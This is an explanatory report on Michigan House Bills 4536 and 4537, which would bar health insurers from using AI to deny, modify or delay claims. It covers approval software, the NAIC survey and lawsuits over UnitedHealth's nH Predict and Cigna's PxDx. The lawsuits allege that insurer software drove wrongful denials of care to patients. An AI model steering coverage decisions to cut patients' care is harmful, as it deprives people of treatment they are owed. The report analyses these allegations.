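# Michigan House Bills 4536 and 4537: limiting health insurers' use of AI in claim decisions

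## How does a health insurer decide whether to pay for care, and where does AI come in?

Michigan House Bills 4536 and 4537 would limit how health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) in deciding whether to pay for care. State Rep. Carrie Rheingans, a Democrat, introduced them in June 2025. In early March 2026 she was campaigning for two bills that Fox 47 News' *Michigan lawmakers push to regulate AI used in health insurance claims* described as a demand for more transparency from insurers. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4536* (2025) summarizes the first bill as a ban on using AI to deny, modify or delay health insurance claims. The second applies the same idea to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

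The effect of such a ban would depend on what software does at each step between a doctor's order and a paid bill. An MRI for back pain can involve nearly all of these steps.

### From the doctor's order to the bill

Suppose the patient's insurer is Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. Before the scan, the insurer may require prior authorization, which means it decides in advance whether to cover the treatment. Blue Cross says in *What Blue Cross is Doing to Improve Our Prior Authorization Process* that the process confirms that care is necessary and appropriate under evidence-based guidelines. Insurers also use it to hold down spending, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid.

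According to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Frequently asked questions about Carelon* (2025), the scan needs prior authorization in a doctor's office, an outpatient department or a freestanding imaging center, but not in an emergency room or during a hospital stay. For most members, the insurer leaves the approval decision to a contractor, Carelon Medical Benefits Management, which handles the high-tech scans listed in Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Radiology procedures (high-tech imaging)* (2026).

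The doctor's staff normally file the request through Carelon's website. Carelon also works for a separate insurer, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, whose instructions, *High Tech Radiology*, call for the reason for the scan, the patient's symptoms, and records of earlier tests and treatments, including how long each treatment lasted. A request without those records is likely to fail. Preparing these requests is a lot of work for a small office. Bobby Mukkamala of the American Medical Association, who runs a practice with his wife, told Fox 47 News that they had hired someone just to deal with prior authorizations.

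Carelon then either issues an authorization number or passes the case to a nurse or physician. If the case is in doubt, Carelon schedules a conversation with the patient's doctor before it decides. It may approve the scan, ask for more documents, approve less than the doctor requested, or refuse. A full or partial refusal is an adverse determination, and so is a decision to reduce or end existing coverage.

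If Carelon approves the scan and the patient has it, the imaging center sends the insurer a claim. The Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services (DIFS), the state's insurance regulator, uses "claim" to mean a provider's request for payment. The insurer then decides whether to pay and how much, in a step called claims review, which usually happens after treatment. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, treats claims review and prior authorization as distinct steps that involve similar decisions and similar rights of appeal.

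Utilization review, the insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary, can happen at both steps. It can come before treatment, after it, or during it, as when an insurer reconsiders a long hospital stay every few days. The word "claim" can also cover one step or both. DIFS uses it for the bill, but the federal rule for employers' health plans also counts requests made before treatment, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs*. Whether a ban on AI in "claims" covers the prior authorization of the MRI depends on which meaning applies.

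### Medical and administrative refusals

Medical necessity is the standard in a policy or law for whether a patient's condition warrants a treatment. Federal Medicaid rules don't define it, so MACPAC defines it as care that is reasonable and needed to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness or injury, and that falls within a covered benefit. To apply such a standard to the MRI, a reviewer has to weigh how bad the symptoms are, what the doctor has already tried, and whether seeing the spine would change the treatment.

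Experts can disagree about whether care is medically necessary, even when they have the whole file. In October 2024 ProPublica reported the case of Little John Cupp, an Ohio man whose doctor twice sought approval for a heart catheterization. EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that reviews requests for many insurers, denied it both times as not medically necessary. Cupp later died of cardiac arrest. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts. Three thought the catheterization was appropriate, and one would have chosen the cheaper stress test that EviCore had approved.

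An insurer can make an administrative decision without assessing the patient's health. It may refuse to pay for the MRI because the claim lacks a procedure code, the imaging center billed the same scan twice, the policy excludes the benefit, or the center is outside the insurer's network. A fixed rule can settle most of these cases, and submitting a corrected form often resolves the problem.

Missing records make it harder to distinguish administrative refusals from medical ones. If the doctor's office leaves out the record of the six weeks of physical therapy that the patient has completed, the insurer can return the request as incomplete, which is an administrative refusal, or refuse it because the file shows no need for a scan, which is a medical one. EviCore told ProPublica that missing information is the most common reason for its denials.

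A patient who gets a denial can first file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to review its own decision. The Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services warns in its guidance that this may take two or three rounds. The insurer must answer within 30 days if the patient has not yet had the care and 60 days if they have, according to a department announcement in InsuranceNewsNet's *More Michiganders are appealing denied health insurance claims*. For its main commercial plans, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan directs doctors to appeal Carelon's decisions to Carelon and patients to appeal them to Blue Cross.

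If the insurer still refuses to pay, the patient can ask DIFS for an external review, a free appeal to a reviewer independent of the insurer. According to the department's form, *Health Care Appeals*, the patient must have had coverage on the date of service, must have finished the internal process (unless the insurer missed its deadline), and must apply within 127 days of the final adverse determination. If an independent medical expert finds the treatment medically necessary, the insurer has to cover it.

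### Three kinds of software

The term AI covers programs that work in quite different ways and leave different amounts of the decision to a human.

Rules-based automation applies fixed instructions written by people. MACPAC, quoting the federal Medicare agency, describes it as a flow chart of if-then statements. A rule for the MRI might approve the request if the patient has had back pain for six weeks and physical therapy has not helped, and otherwise send it to a nurse. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* (2024), which NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, wrote for consumer representatives to the national association of insurance regulators, gives a similar example. The health plan programs the criteria, and the software immediately approves certain common, low-cost requests and flags all others for a nurse. The software can therefore approve a request that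 no person ever sees, while people decide the denials.

Rules can also deny requests on administrative grounds. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically denies requests that are incomplete or that concern a service needing no authorization, then sends the provider the reason and instructions to resubmit. Whether any of these rules count as AI depends on how the term is defined. NORC uses it for its approve-or-flag example, while people MACPAC interviewed stressed the need to distinguish rules-based algorithms from systems that learn from data.

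A predictive model learns patterns from past cases and uses them to estimate how a new one will turn out. Former employees of EviCore told ProPublica, which investigated the company with the Capitol Forum, that its software scores each request by its chance of approval. Some insiders call the software "the dial." The company chooses a threshold for the scores. Imagine three MRI requests with scores of 97, 85 and 60 percent. With the threshold at 95, the software approves the first and sends the other two to nurses and doctors. With the threshold at 75, it approves the first two and sends only the third for review.

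So this model sorts requests and approves some of them. At EviCore, only a doctor can deny a request. But doctors can deny only the requests that reach them, so a higher threshold makes more denials possible even if the medical guidelines and the patients stay the same. Cigna, answering for EviCore, told ProPublica that the company uses algorithms in some clinical programs and only to speed up the approval of appropriate care. That is compatible with the former employees' account, because the software does speed up approval for every request above the threshold, which the company sets.

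A patient can also contest a written rule more easily than a predictive model's score, because the patient can read the rule and argue against it. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, point out that predictive models offer little information about what drove a particular approval or denial.

NORC also describes a learning model that can itself approve or deny a request, or escalate it to a nurse. The nurse's decisions on escalated cases become new training data. If nurses approve nearly every escalated request for one treatment, the model begins to approve such requests without sending them to a nurse. It can pick up the nurses' errors and biases in the same way. It is unclear how far insurers have adopted such models. NORC presents this one as one of the ways plans use AI today, but names no plan. The states, Medicaid plans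 and other organizations that told MACPAC they used automation for these decisions consistently said that their tools do not make adverse decisions on medical necessity, but these were their own accounts of their tools.

Generative models produce new text or images from patterns in very large amounts of existing material. Insurers use them mainly to read and summarize text. In another of NORC's examples, a program searches the patient's claims history, the coverage terms, the doctor's request and the plan's clinical guidance, then compiles the relevant information into one report for a nurse. NORC attributes this to natural language processing, the broader category of software that handles human language. An executive at a regional health plan described a similar system at their company. State Medicaid programs told MACPAC that they use generative AI for related tasks, such as turning the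 free text of a request into structured data and summarizing reviewers' notes for an appeal. Generative models can also draft the letter that explains a denial.

A summarizing tool doesn't formally sort or decide requests. It is harder to say whether it recommends an outcome, since the nurse starts from what the software selected. Mello and colleagues worry that a summary can give reviewers a preconceived notion of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that, for complex requests, a medical professional judges the case without an AI-made summary and a recommended denial. They don't measure the effect, but the pace of the work makes it plausible. Gail Miller, a physician who joined EviCore in 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, which allows an average of at most four minutes per case and leaves little time to check a summary against the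 patient's records.

Insurers can also use these tools in sequence. Suppose a language model processes the doctor's notes on the back pain and misses the line about physical therapy. The request then fails the rule for MRIs and goes to a nurse, along with a summary that also leaves out the therapy. The nurse passes the request to a doctor, who denies it because of the software's mistake.

### AI in the hands of doctors and patients

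Hospitals also use AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* lists writing prior authorization requests and suggesting billing codes from a patient's chart among hospitals' uses of generative AI. In one case study that MACPAC cites, drafting a request letter for orthopedic surgery took ten minutes, down from one to two hours. Other tools check a request for missing documents before it is sent, which for the MRI could prevent the omission that leads to a denial.

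Providers have money at stake too. Some clinicians use "ambient scribes," programs that write up a visit for the medical record, and KFF notes that these records can help providers assign billing codes that pay more. An insurer's software may therefore review a bill that the provider's software helped write.

After a denial, patients and their doctors can use AI to draft an appeal from the medical record, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. Some of these services for patients charge a fee, and others are free. Providers can also buy tools that predict which denials an appeal is likely to overturn. Mello and colleagues warn that these predictions may rest on the insurer's past rulings. Providers would then file fewer appeals of the kinds an insurer has rejected, giving the insurer a reason to keep rejecting them.

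## What do the two bills say, and what has happened to them?

Each bill would add one sentence to an existing Michigan law. *House Bill No. 4536* (2025) would add section 3406ss to the Insurance Code of 1956. The section would forbid any insurer that issues or renews a health insurance policy in the state to "deny, modify, or delay a claim based on a review using artificial intelligence." *House Bill No. 4537* (2025) would add section 107b to the Social Welfare Act of 1939, applying the same ban to claims under the "medical assistance program," the act's name for Medicaid.

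Medicaid has its own bill because a different statute governs it. HB 4537 covers the private health plans that Michigan pays to insure Medicaid enrollees. It also covers "the department," meaning the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the program, so the ban would also apply when the state reviews a Medicaid claim itself.

Either bill could take effect without the other, although Michigan legislators often link related bills so that none takes effect unless all of them pass. The Legislature could therefore adopt the ban for private insurers and drop the one for Medicaid, or the reverse. Neither bill sets a start date, so under the state constitution each would take effect 90 days after the end of the session that passed it, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to give it immediate effect.

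### What the bills leave out

Neither bill defines "artificial intelligence," "review" or "claim." A court or regulator would have to decide, for example, whether the ban covers rules-based automation or prior authorization requests.

The bills would not require insurers to disclose their use of software in reviewing claims. If an insurer refused to pay for the MRI for back pain, it would not have to tell the patient or the doctor whether software had reviewed the case. Without knowing that, the patient could not tell whether the insurer had broken the law.

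The bills would ban AI denials, but they don't require a doctor or anyone else to review claims, and they set no qualifications for reviewers. They also include no fine, no right for patients to sue and no duty for insurers to reopen claims they wrongly denied. Enforcement would depend on whatever powers the Insurance Code and the Social Welfare Act already provide.

HB 4536's official short title, which MichiganVotes reproduces, describes the ban slightly differently from the bill's operative sentence. The title refers to a prohibition on using AI tools to make decisions about claims, which, taken literally, would include approvals. The operative sentence doesn't restrict approvals, but it could cover a denial that a person issues after an AI review, which the title doesn't mention. Only the operative sentence would go into the Insurance Code.

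A bill in Congress, the Doctors Not AI Act, includes much of what the two Michigan bills lack. U.S. Rep. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, helped introduce it. According to Barrett (2026), the bill would require a qualified, licensed health care professional to make any finding that a treatment is not medically necessary. It would also require insurers to disclose their use of AI in claims reviews and give patients the AI-generated information used in the decision.

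### The Fox 47 story

The bills in a March 2026 story by Fox 47 News, a Lansing television station, called for transparency and dealt with prior authorizations and treatment plans. The text of HB 4536 and HB 4537 doesn't mention prior authorizations or treatment plans.

Rheingans's own argument in the story was that "AI is not a physician, AI does not have a medical degree," and that Michigan has not licensed it as a provider. She also predicted that unchecked use of AI would reduce what insurers cover and what hospitals offer to the bare minimum. The story gives no evidence for that prediction, which is much broader than anything the bills address.

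Mukkamala, the American Medical Association doctor who had hired someone to handle prior authorizations, objected to AI that works without guidelines or "human backup" when commenting on a survey of how many insurers use AI or plan to. He said his practice's workload had grown since AI became part of the process, because an employee who could be talking to patients now deals with an insurer's AI. This is one practice's experience, and the complaint is partly about prior authorization itself, which burdened doctors before insurers automated it.

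The third speaker was Kristina Giyaur, a partner at MD-RX Law, a New York firm that specializes in taking on insurance companies. Giyaur was concerned that many patients will abandon treatment when they face an obstacle, and that the doctors who prescribed it won't have time to pursue the matter. That could happen after any denial, but it matters more for AI if software lets an insurer issue more denials, or issue them faster, than its staff could alone. Giyaur said AI should not have the final word on whether a patient receives care.

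These arguments support requiring a qualified person to make the decision, and perhaps requiring insurers to disclose when they use AI. The bills include neither requirement. They restrict the use of AI in the review, which may go further than Mukkamala or Giyaur asked. Giyaur called the lawmakers' effort a step in the right direction when responding to the lack of a disclosure requirement, but HB 4536 and 4537 would not add one.

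The story doesn't identify the bills. The published text has a placeholder in capital letters where their numbers should be, marking the numbers and status as pending. According to a note at the end, the station used AI to help convert its on-air report to text, and its editors verify all its reporting. They evidently missed the placeholder.

The best evidence for which bills Rheingans meant is LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a page that tracks Michigan legislation. In late March 2026 it listed four bills for the 2025–2026 session. Rheingans sponsored two of them, HB 4536 and HB 4537, which match the story in sponsor, subject and number of bills. Rep. Sarah Lightner sponsored the other two, which dealt with crimes committed using AI and safety standards for AI developers. A tracker can miss a bill, so the match is strong but not certain.

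Alternatively, Rheingans may have intended to add disclosure duties later. A Michigan committee can replace the whole text of a bill with a new version, called a substitute. But in May 2026 PRIA, another service that tracks legislation, still listed only the original text of HB 4536, and there is no known later pair of bills from Rheingans with disclosure duties. "Transparency" was probably a loose description of a ban.

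### Back and forth between committees

Rheingans introduced both bills on June 3, 2025, with ten co-sponsors. All 11 were Democrats. Republicans controlled the House by 58 seats to 52, according to the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee's *Michigan Archives* page. The lack of a Republican sponsor mattered because the majority party runs the committees, and a committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing.

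The bills went first to the Committee on Communications and Technology, which suited a bill about AI better than one about paying medical claims. *House Committee Chairs and Members Announced* (Gullett, 2025) reported that House Speaker Matt Hall had named Jaime Greene, a fellow Republican, as the committee's chair that January.

On September 18, 2025, the House transferred both bills to the Committee on Insurance, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025), the chamber's official record. Rep. Bryan Posthumus, the Republican floor leader, moved to suspend a House rule and then to discharge the technology committee, which means taking the bills away from it. The House placed each bill on "second reading" and then, on another motion from Posthumus, referred it to the insurance committee.

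The bills were on second reading only briefly, while moving from one committee to another, and the House did not debate them or vote on their merits. Someone who looks up their history could mistake this step for progress, because second reading is normally when the full House debates and amends a bill that a committee has approved.

The journal records no reason for the transfer, but the other business that day suggests that it had little to do with health insurance. Posthumus made the same motions for 13 bills from the technology committee, including Lightner's bill on AI developers and proposals on social media accounts for minors, a state depository for gold and silver, digital assets, and landlord-tenant relations. The House split the bills among four committees, and only Rheingans's two went to Insurance.

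Six months later, on March 19, 2026, the House reversed the move and sent HB 4536 back to Communications and Technology, according to PRIA's timeline. LegiList's *HB 4537* gives the same date for the last action on the Medicaid bill. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538* shows that the landlord-tenant bill, which has nothing to do with insurers, also went back to the technology committee that day. The House's reason is unknown, but a general reshuffling of committee work is more likely than a response to the Fox 47 story about two weeks earlier.

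There is no sign that either committee held a hearing on the bills. In December 2025, Open States, which compiles records from the Legislature's website, showed no votes on HB 4536 and no related documents, such as the summaries that legislative staff prepare when a committee takes up a bill. PRIA still showed no roll-call votes in May 2026.

On the same day in September that it transferred Rheingans's bills, the House moved a bill by Republican Rep. Bill Schuette from the technology committee to the Committee on Economic Competitiveness. Open States lists a staff summary of Schuette's bill from November 2025 and a summary of a proposed substitute from December. The bill then went back to the full House with a committee's recommendation. By December, Rheingans's bills had been in their new committee just as long, but had no such summaries.

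Little is known about who supports or opposes the bills, partly because they have not had a hearing. Insurers, hospitals and doctors' groups usually put their positions on record at hearings, and none is known to have stated one on these bills. Mukkamala came closest in his remarks to Fox 47, but the quoted comments are about unregulated AI in general and do not endorse a particular bill.

### The speaker's proposal

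In October 2026 Hall, the Republican House Speaker, said he wanted to stop health insurers from using AI to deny patients' claims, according to *Michigan House Speaker wants AI restrictions for hospital pricing* (Arney, 2026). Rheingans's bills had been in the House for 16 months by then.

Hall started with rising costs, which he said small businesses were telling his office about. He said the many interest groups in health care "all point the finger at each other." His proposal would bar hospitals from using AI to work out the maximum price for a service and bar insurers from using it to deny claims. Rheingans's bills place no limits on hospitals, but they cover delays and changes to claims as well as denials. Hall's proposal, at least as Arney reported it, does not cover delays or changes.

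Arney's report mentions no bill, and Hall is not known to have introduced one on the subject since. As speaker, he could have acted on the insurance half of the plan without a new bill by pressing for a hearing on HB 4536. The proposal came less than four weeks before an election in which his party was defending its House majority, so it may have been more a campaign position than a legislative plan. Still, it suggests that Republican dislike of the idea does not fully explain the ban's lack of progress.

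### The end of the session

A Michigan legislature lasts two years. Bills unfinished at the end of the first year carry over to the second, as HB 4536 and 4537 did from 2025 to 2026. Bills unfinished at the end of the second year lapse. A legislator who wants to try again must introduce a new bill, which gets a new number and starts in committee. In early December, *Michigan Legislature running out of time to pass housing bills* (Jackson, 2026) described the same prospect for a group of affordable housing bills.

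In practice, the deadline for the House to pass its own bills comes before the end of the year, because the state constitution forbids the Legislature to pass a bill until each chamber has had it for at least five days. Rheingans's bills had long since met that requirement in the House. But if the House had passed them on Thursday, December 3, the Senate would have had to hold them into the following week before voting. If a House bill reaches the Senate too late, there are not enough session days left to pass it, even if a majority of senators would support it.

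That deadline has now passed. On December 4, 2026, Begay and Jackson (2026), in *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window*, reported that the House's opportunity to advance its own bills had effectively ended that week. Neither of Rheingans's bills is known to have left committee by then. Some lawmakers had expected little from the weeks after the election in any case, according to Hermani (2026), in *Gretchen Whitmer urges more action on housing. But will lame-duck be lame?*

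The bills have not formally lapsed, because the session has not ended. The Senate could still add their wording to an insurance bill that the House has already passed, though nothing suggests that anyone is trying to do this. The addition would have to fit that bill's original purpose, and the House would have to agree to it.

### Prospects for 2027

The next Legislature will be more favorable to the bills' sponsors because Democrats will control the committees in which the bills stalled. The party won at least 60 of the 110 House seats in November 2026, according to unofficial results in *Democrats take full control of Legislature, Michigan government. What to expect* (Hermani, 2026). It also appeared to have increased its Senate majority from 20 to 23 of 38 seats, and Democrat Jocelyn Benson won the governorship. House Democrats have chosen Ranjeev Puri as the next speaker (CBS News, *Michigan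 House elects new leadership as Democrats reclaim majority*).

Rheingans was running for re-election against Justin Griffis in the 47th District, which covers parts of Washtenaw and Jackson counties (Longoria, 2026, *Michigan House 47th District race heating up for Rheingans and Griffis*). No confirmed result has turned up. If Rheingans won, she can reintroduce the bills in January. Any other member could also do so, including a Republican who agrees with Hall.

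Control of the House removes one obstacle but doesn't make the ban a priority. In her victory speech, Benson promised a state voting rights act. When Democrats last controlled both chambers and the governorship, in 2023 and 2024, they moved quickly on guns, clean energy, and union and gay rights. A bill on insurers' use of AI would compete for time with the new majority's priorities. Its sponsors would also have to decide whether to reuse the 2025 sentence or write a longer bill with the disclosure duties mentioned on Fox 47.

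## How widely do insurers use AI, and does it lead to wrongful denials?

The case for a bill in the next Legislature, whether it reuses the 2025 sentence or is longer, depends on how insurers use AI and whether patients lose care as a result. Most large insurers use AI somewhere in their business, and many use it to approve care, but few report using it to deny care. The evidence of wrongful denials comes mostly from undecided lawsuits and from appeal statistics that don't separate software's mistakes from people's.

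### The regulators' survey

The most detailed count comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. Its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports that 78 of the 93 companies that answered, or 84 percent, were using AI. Another eight were planning or exploring its use, and seven had no plans for it.

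Sixteen states, not including Michigan, ran the survey under their legal power to examine insurers' conduct. They sent the questions on October 31, 2024, and set a deadline of January 22, 2025, so the figures are nearly two years old. A company had to respond if it collected more than $250 million in premiums nationwide and did business in one of the 16 states, or if it held a significant share of a market in one of them. The 93 companies may include national insurers that also sell in Michigan, but each company's answers are confidential.

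The survey covered student plans and fully insured major medical plans, in which the insurer bears the cost of claims. It left out self-insured plans, in which an employer pays claims from its own money, as well as Medicaid and Medicare, so it provides no evidence about the Medicaid plans that HB 4537 would regulate. The main evidence on Medicaid plans is still what some plans and state programs told MACPAC about their own tools.

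The regulators defined AI as models that can "simulate learning in performing tasks." This included generalized linear models, a standard statistical method that insurers used long before the current wave of AI. It excluded scorecards that always give the same decision for the same characteristics. A model that estimates the chance of approval for an MRI request would count, but a fixed rule that approves the scan after six weeks of back pain would not. The 84 percent figure therefore includes the use of some fairly simple statistical models and leaves out much of the rules-based automation that patients might also call AI.

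Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, summarized the survey results for other regulators in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). He cautioned that they apply to insurers' predictive models in general, including simple ones. This broad definition of AI complicates comparisons with other kinds of insurance. About 92 percent of health insurers were using, planning or exploring AI, compared with 88 percent of car insurers in an earlier survey, but the car insurers' figure left out generalized linear models.

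### Approvals and denials

The 84 percent figure is a poor measure of how many insurers use AI to refuse care, because a company counted as a user even if it had AI only in marketing or fraud detection. Figures for particular tasks are more useful. The table gives those that DeFrain and colleagues report for the 76 surveyed companies that sold individual major medical plans, which people buy for themselves rather than get through an employer.

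| Task for which companies used, planned or were exploring AI | Research | Proof of concept | Prototype | In production | Total, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing prior authorization requests for approval | 15 | 6 | 2 | 29 | 52 |
| Reviewing prior authorization requests for denial | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Determining whether a treatment needs prior authorization | 19 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 26 |
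| Utilization management | 11 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 54 |

The 52 companies in the first row make up 68 percent of the 76, and the nine in the second row make up 12 percent. Both counts include companies that were only exploring the idea. In 38 percent of companies, AI systems already in production reviewed requests for possible approval, and in 5 percent they reviewed them for possible denial. The pattern was similar for employers' plans. Among the 67 companies selling to small employers, 47 used, planned to use or were exploring AI for approvals, and seven for denials. Among the 66 selling to large employers, the numbers were 45 for approvals and five for denials.

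These answers depend on how a company classifies a program that approves some requests and passes the rest on for review. One insurer wrote that its model was meant to approve a request automatically or send it to a person, "and NOT to deny authorizations." Another said it let contractors automate approvals only. A third described software from a contractor, Cohere, that scores requests using clinicians' past decisions and approves those above a set threshold, much like EviCore's "dial."

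An insurer that uses such software can truthfully report that AI denies nothing, even if the threshold affects the number of denials. The survey can't show the size of that effect because the regulators did not collect the thresholds, the number of denials or the number of mistakes. The published results also don't show what the software does at the four companies that already used AI to review requests for denial, or whether a doctor makes the final decision there.

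The regulators asked how much of the companies' AI runs without human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered that none of their algorithms run that way, 21 put the share at 5 percent, and two put it at 75 percent. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether it covered the spelling software in Outlook. The percentages are shares of all the algorithms a company uses, so they don't measure how many coverage decisions are made without human intervention.

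Insurers also use AI to review claims after treatment. For individual plans, 18 companies had systems in production that fast-tracked claims with no sign of fraud, and 22 had systems that flagged suspicious claims. Eighteen companies used, planned or were exploring AI for downcoding, in which the insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. Downcoded claims are still paid, though at a lower rate, so they would not appear in a count of denials.

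Humphreys reports that 63 of 84 insurers tested the results of their algorithms for bias and 59 audited their models. Testing for bias may not catch wrongful denials, because a model that is equally wrong about every group of patients could pass.

### Three misleading percentages

The Fox 47 News story about Rheingans's bills cited two figures from the survey, both imprecisely. It reported that 71 percent of medical insurers were using AI or planning to. That figure is the share of companies selling individual plans that used, planned to use or were exploring AI in utilization management. Of all the companies surveyed, 84 percent already used AI for some purpose.

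"Utilization management" had a broad meaning in the survey. Of the 54 companies that made up the 71 percent, 42 listed preventing hospital readmissions and 39 listed wellness activities. Only 24 listed prospective review, which takes place before treatment, and 14 listed concurrent review, which takes place during it. An insurer could count toward the 71 percent by using a model to identify patients who might need a call from a nurse.

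The station also reported that 68 percent of insurers planned to use AI to approve prior authorizations, though more than half of those companies already had a system in production. Mukkamala found the statistics troubling, but the 68 percent figure is for approvals. The story did not include the corresponding figure for denials, which was 12 percent.

The third figure comes from the regulators. Humphreys lists prior authorization as the area of insurers' business where AI was least often in production, at 29 percent, compared with 70 percent for utilization management and fraud detection. The 29 percent excludes answers of "not applicable," so it is not a share of all insurers. On prior authorization, the full report records 18 answers of "already in production," 44 that gave a future date and 31 of "not applicable." The 18 answers are 29 percent of the 62 applicable ones and 19 percent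 of all 93.

Even the figure of 18 is doubtful, because in a later part of the same survey 29 companies said they had AI in production for approving prior authorizations in their individual plans alone. Companies may have counted contractors' software in one answer and not in the other. That would fit another result from the survey, in which 28 companies said they had AI from utilization management contractors in production. But this is a guess, and the survey report doesn't reconcile the numbers. The safest reading is that between a fifth and two-fifths of these insurers were using AI in prior authorization by early 2025, nearly always to approve requests.

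### The nH Predict lawsuits

The best-known allegations of harm concern nH Predict, a predictive model owned by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. The patients needed care after leaving the hospital and were in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that provide Medicare benefits under federal rules. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, so his family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed in November 2023.

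Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, describes the case in a newsletter article, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). He writes that nH Predict compares a new patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment. According to Potter, internal documents showed that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline.

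For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. The target would leave employees almost no discretion if it applied to each patient. If it applied to the average stay, they could offset longer stays for some patients with shorter stays for others.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict model decides anything. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers say naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. The coordinators refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who examine the patient's clinical information and apply Medicare's criteria. The lawyers say these physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

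The coordinators do use it, though. The company says the model helps them plan for the patient's return home, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety devices, and decide when to next check whether the patient still needs to be in the facility. The company also says they have not used it in prior authorization since May 2023, so at least some apparently did before then.

The review dates matter because they affect when a patient's coverage is at risk. Suppose the model projects a stay of 17 days for a patient whose own doctor expects 30. The coordinator schedules a review for day 17, doubts that the patient still needs the facility, and refers the case to a physician, who ends the coverage. A person made the decision, as UnitedHealth says, but without the projection the review might have come a week later. Whether the denial was wrong still depends on the patient's condition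 on day 17, so it can't be judged from either side's general account of the software.

The lawsuit may not settle the question either. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the issue is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by proving that software made the decisions, even if some of the patients no longer needed the care.

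That order, from March 2026, gave the plaintiffs access to much of the relevant evidence. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce records from its internal AI review board and from government investigations of its use of AI in care after hospital stays. It can withhold the source code and the underlying data. The court did not decide whether the company uses the model to make coverage decisions.

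An answer is at least a year away. In May, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense based on having filed its premiums with federal regulators. The plaintiffs mainly seek damages for what members overpaid for plans that promised review by people, with losses from the breach itself as an alternative (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

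### Humana and the Senate investigation

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used nH Predict and faces a similar suit in Kentucky. The plaintiffs allege that Humana's employees risked their jobs if they departed from the model's projections, and that the company refused to show patients the reports on them. They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, Humana and naviHealth would ask for new medical records and issue another denial, forcing the patient to start again. If a patient reached an administrative law judge, they say, Humana would agree to pay, which prevented further scrutiny of the model.

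Humana moved to dismiss the suit, mainly on jurisdictional grounds. It argued that the patients should have completed Medicare's appeals process, that they had sued the wrong defendant, and that federal law displaced their claims. In a 2025 *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, a judge of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of the suit and let part go ahead. She reasoned that the patients could prove some claims, including breach of contract, without showing that Humana owed them more care. The decision does not confirm the plaintiffs' allegations about the software, because judges must assume that a complaint's factual allegations are true when they rule on a motion of this kind.

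The Kentucky case is also at an early stage. The *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026, to ask permission to sue on behalf of a class. Humana's response is due on January 13, 2027.

The strongest evidence from outside the lawsuits is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to a summary of the report by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

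The timing suggests that the model raised the denial rate, but other changes happened at the same time. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth began reviewing its members' care in July 2019 and that it did not use nH Predict for them before then. The contractor's employees, training, procedures and software therefore all arrived together, and any of them could have raised the rate. A higher rate also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong, since the earlier reviewers could have been approving care that Medicare's rules did not cover. The Senate figure does show that the change of system made a real difference to patients.

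### Denials by fixed rule

Some of the most damaging allegations about automated denials involve software that doesn't learn from data. Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it justified. If the two don't match, the claim can go into a batch for denial. According to Potter, the plaintiffs in a California lawsuit allege that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

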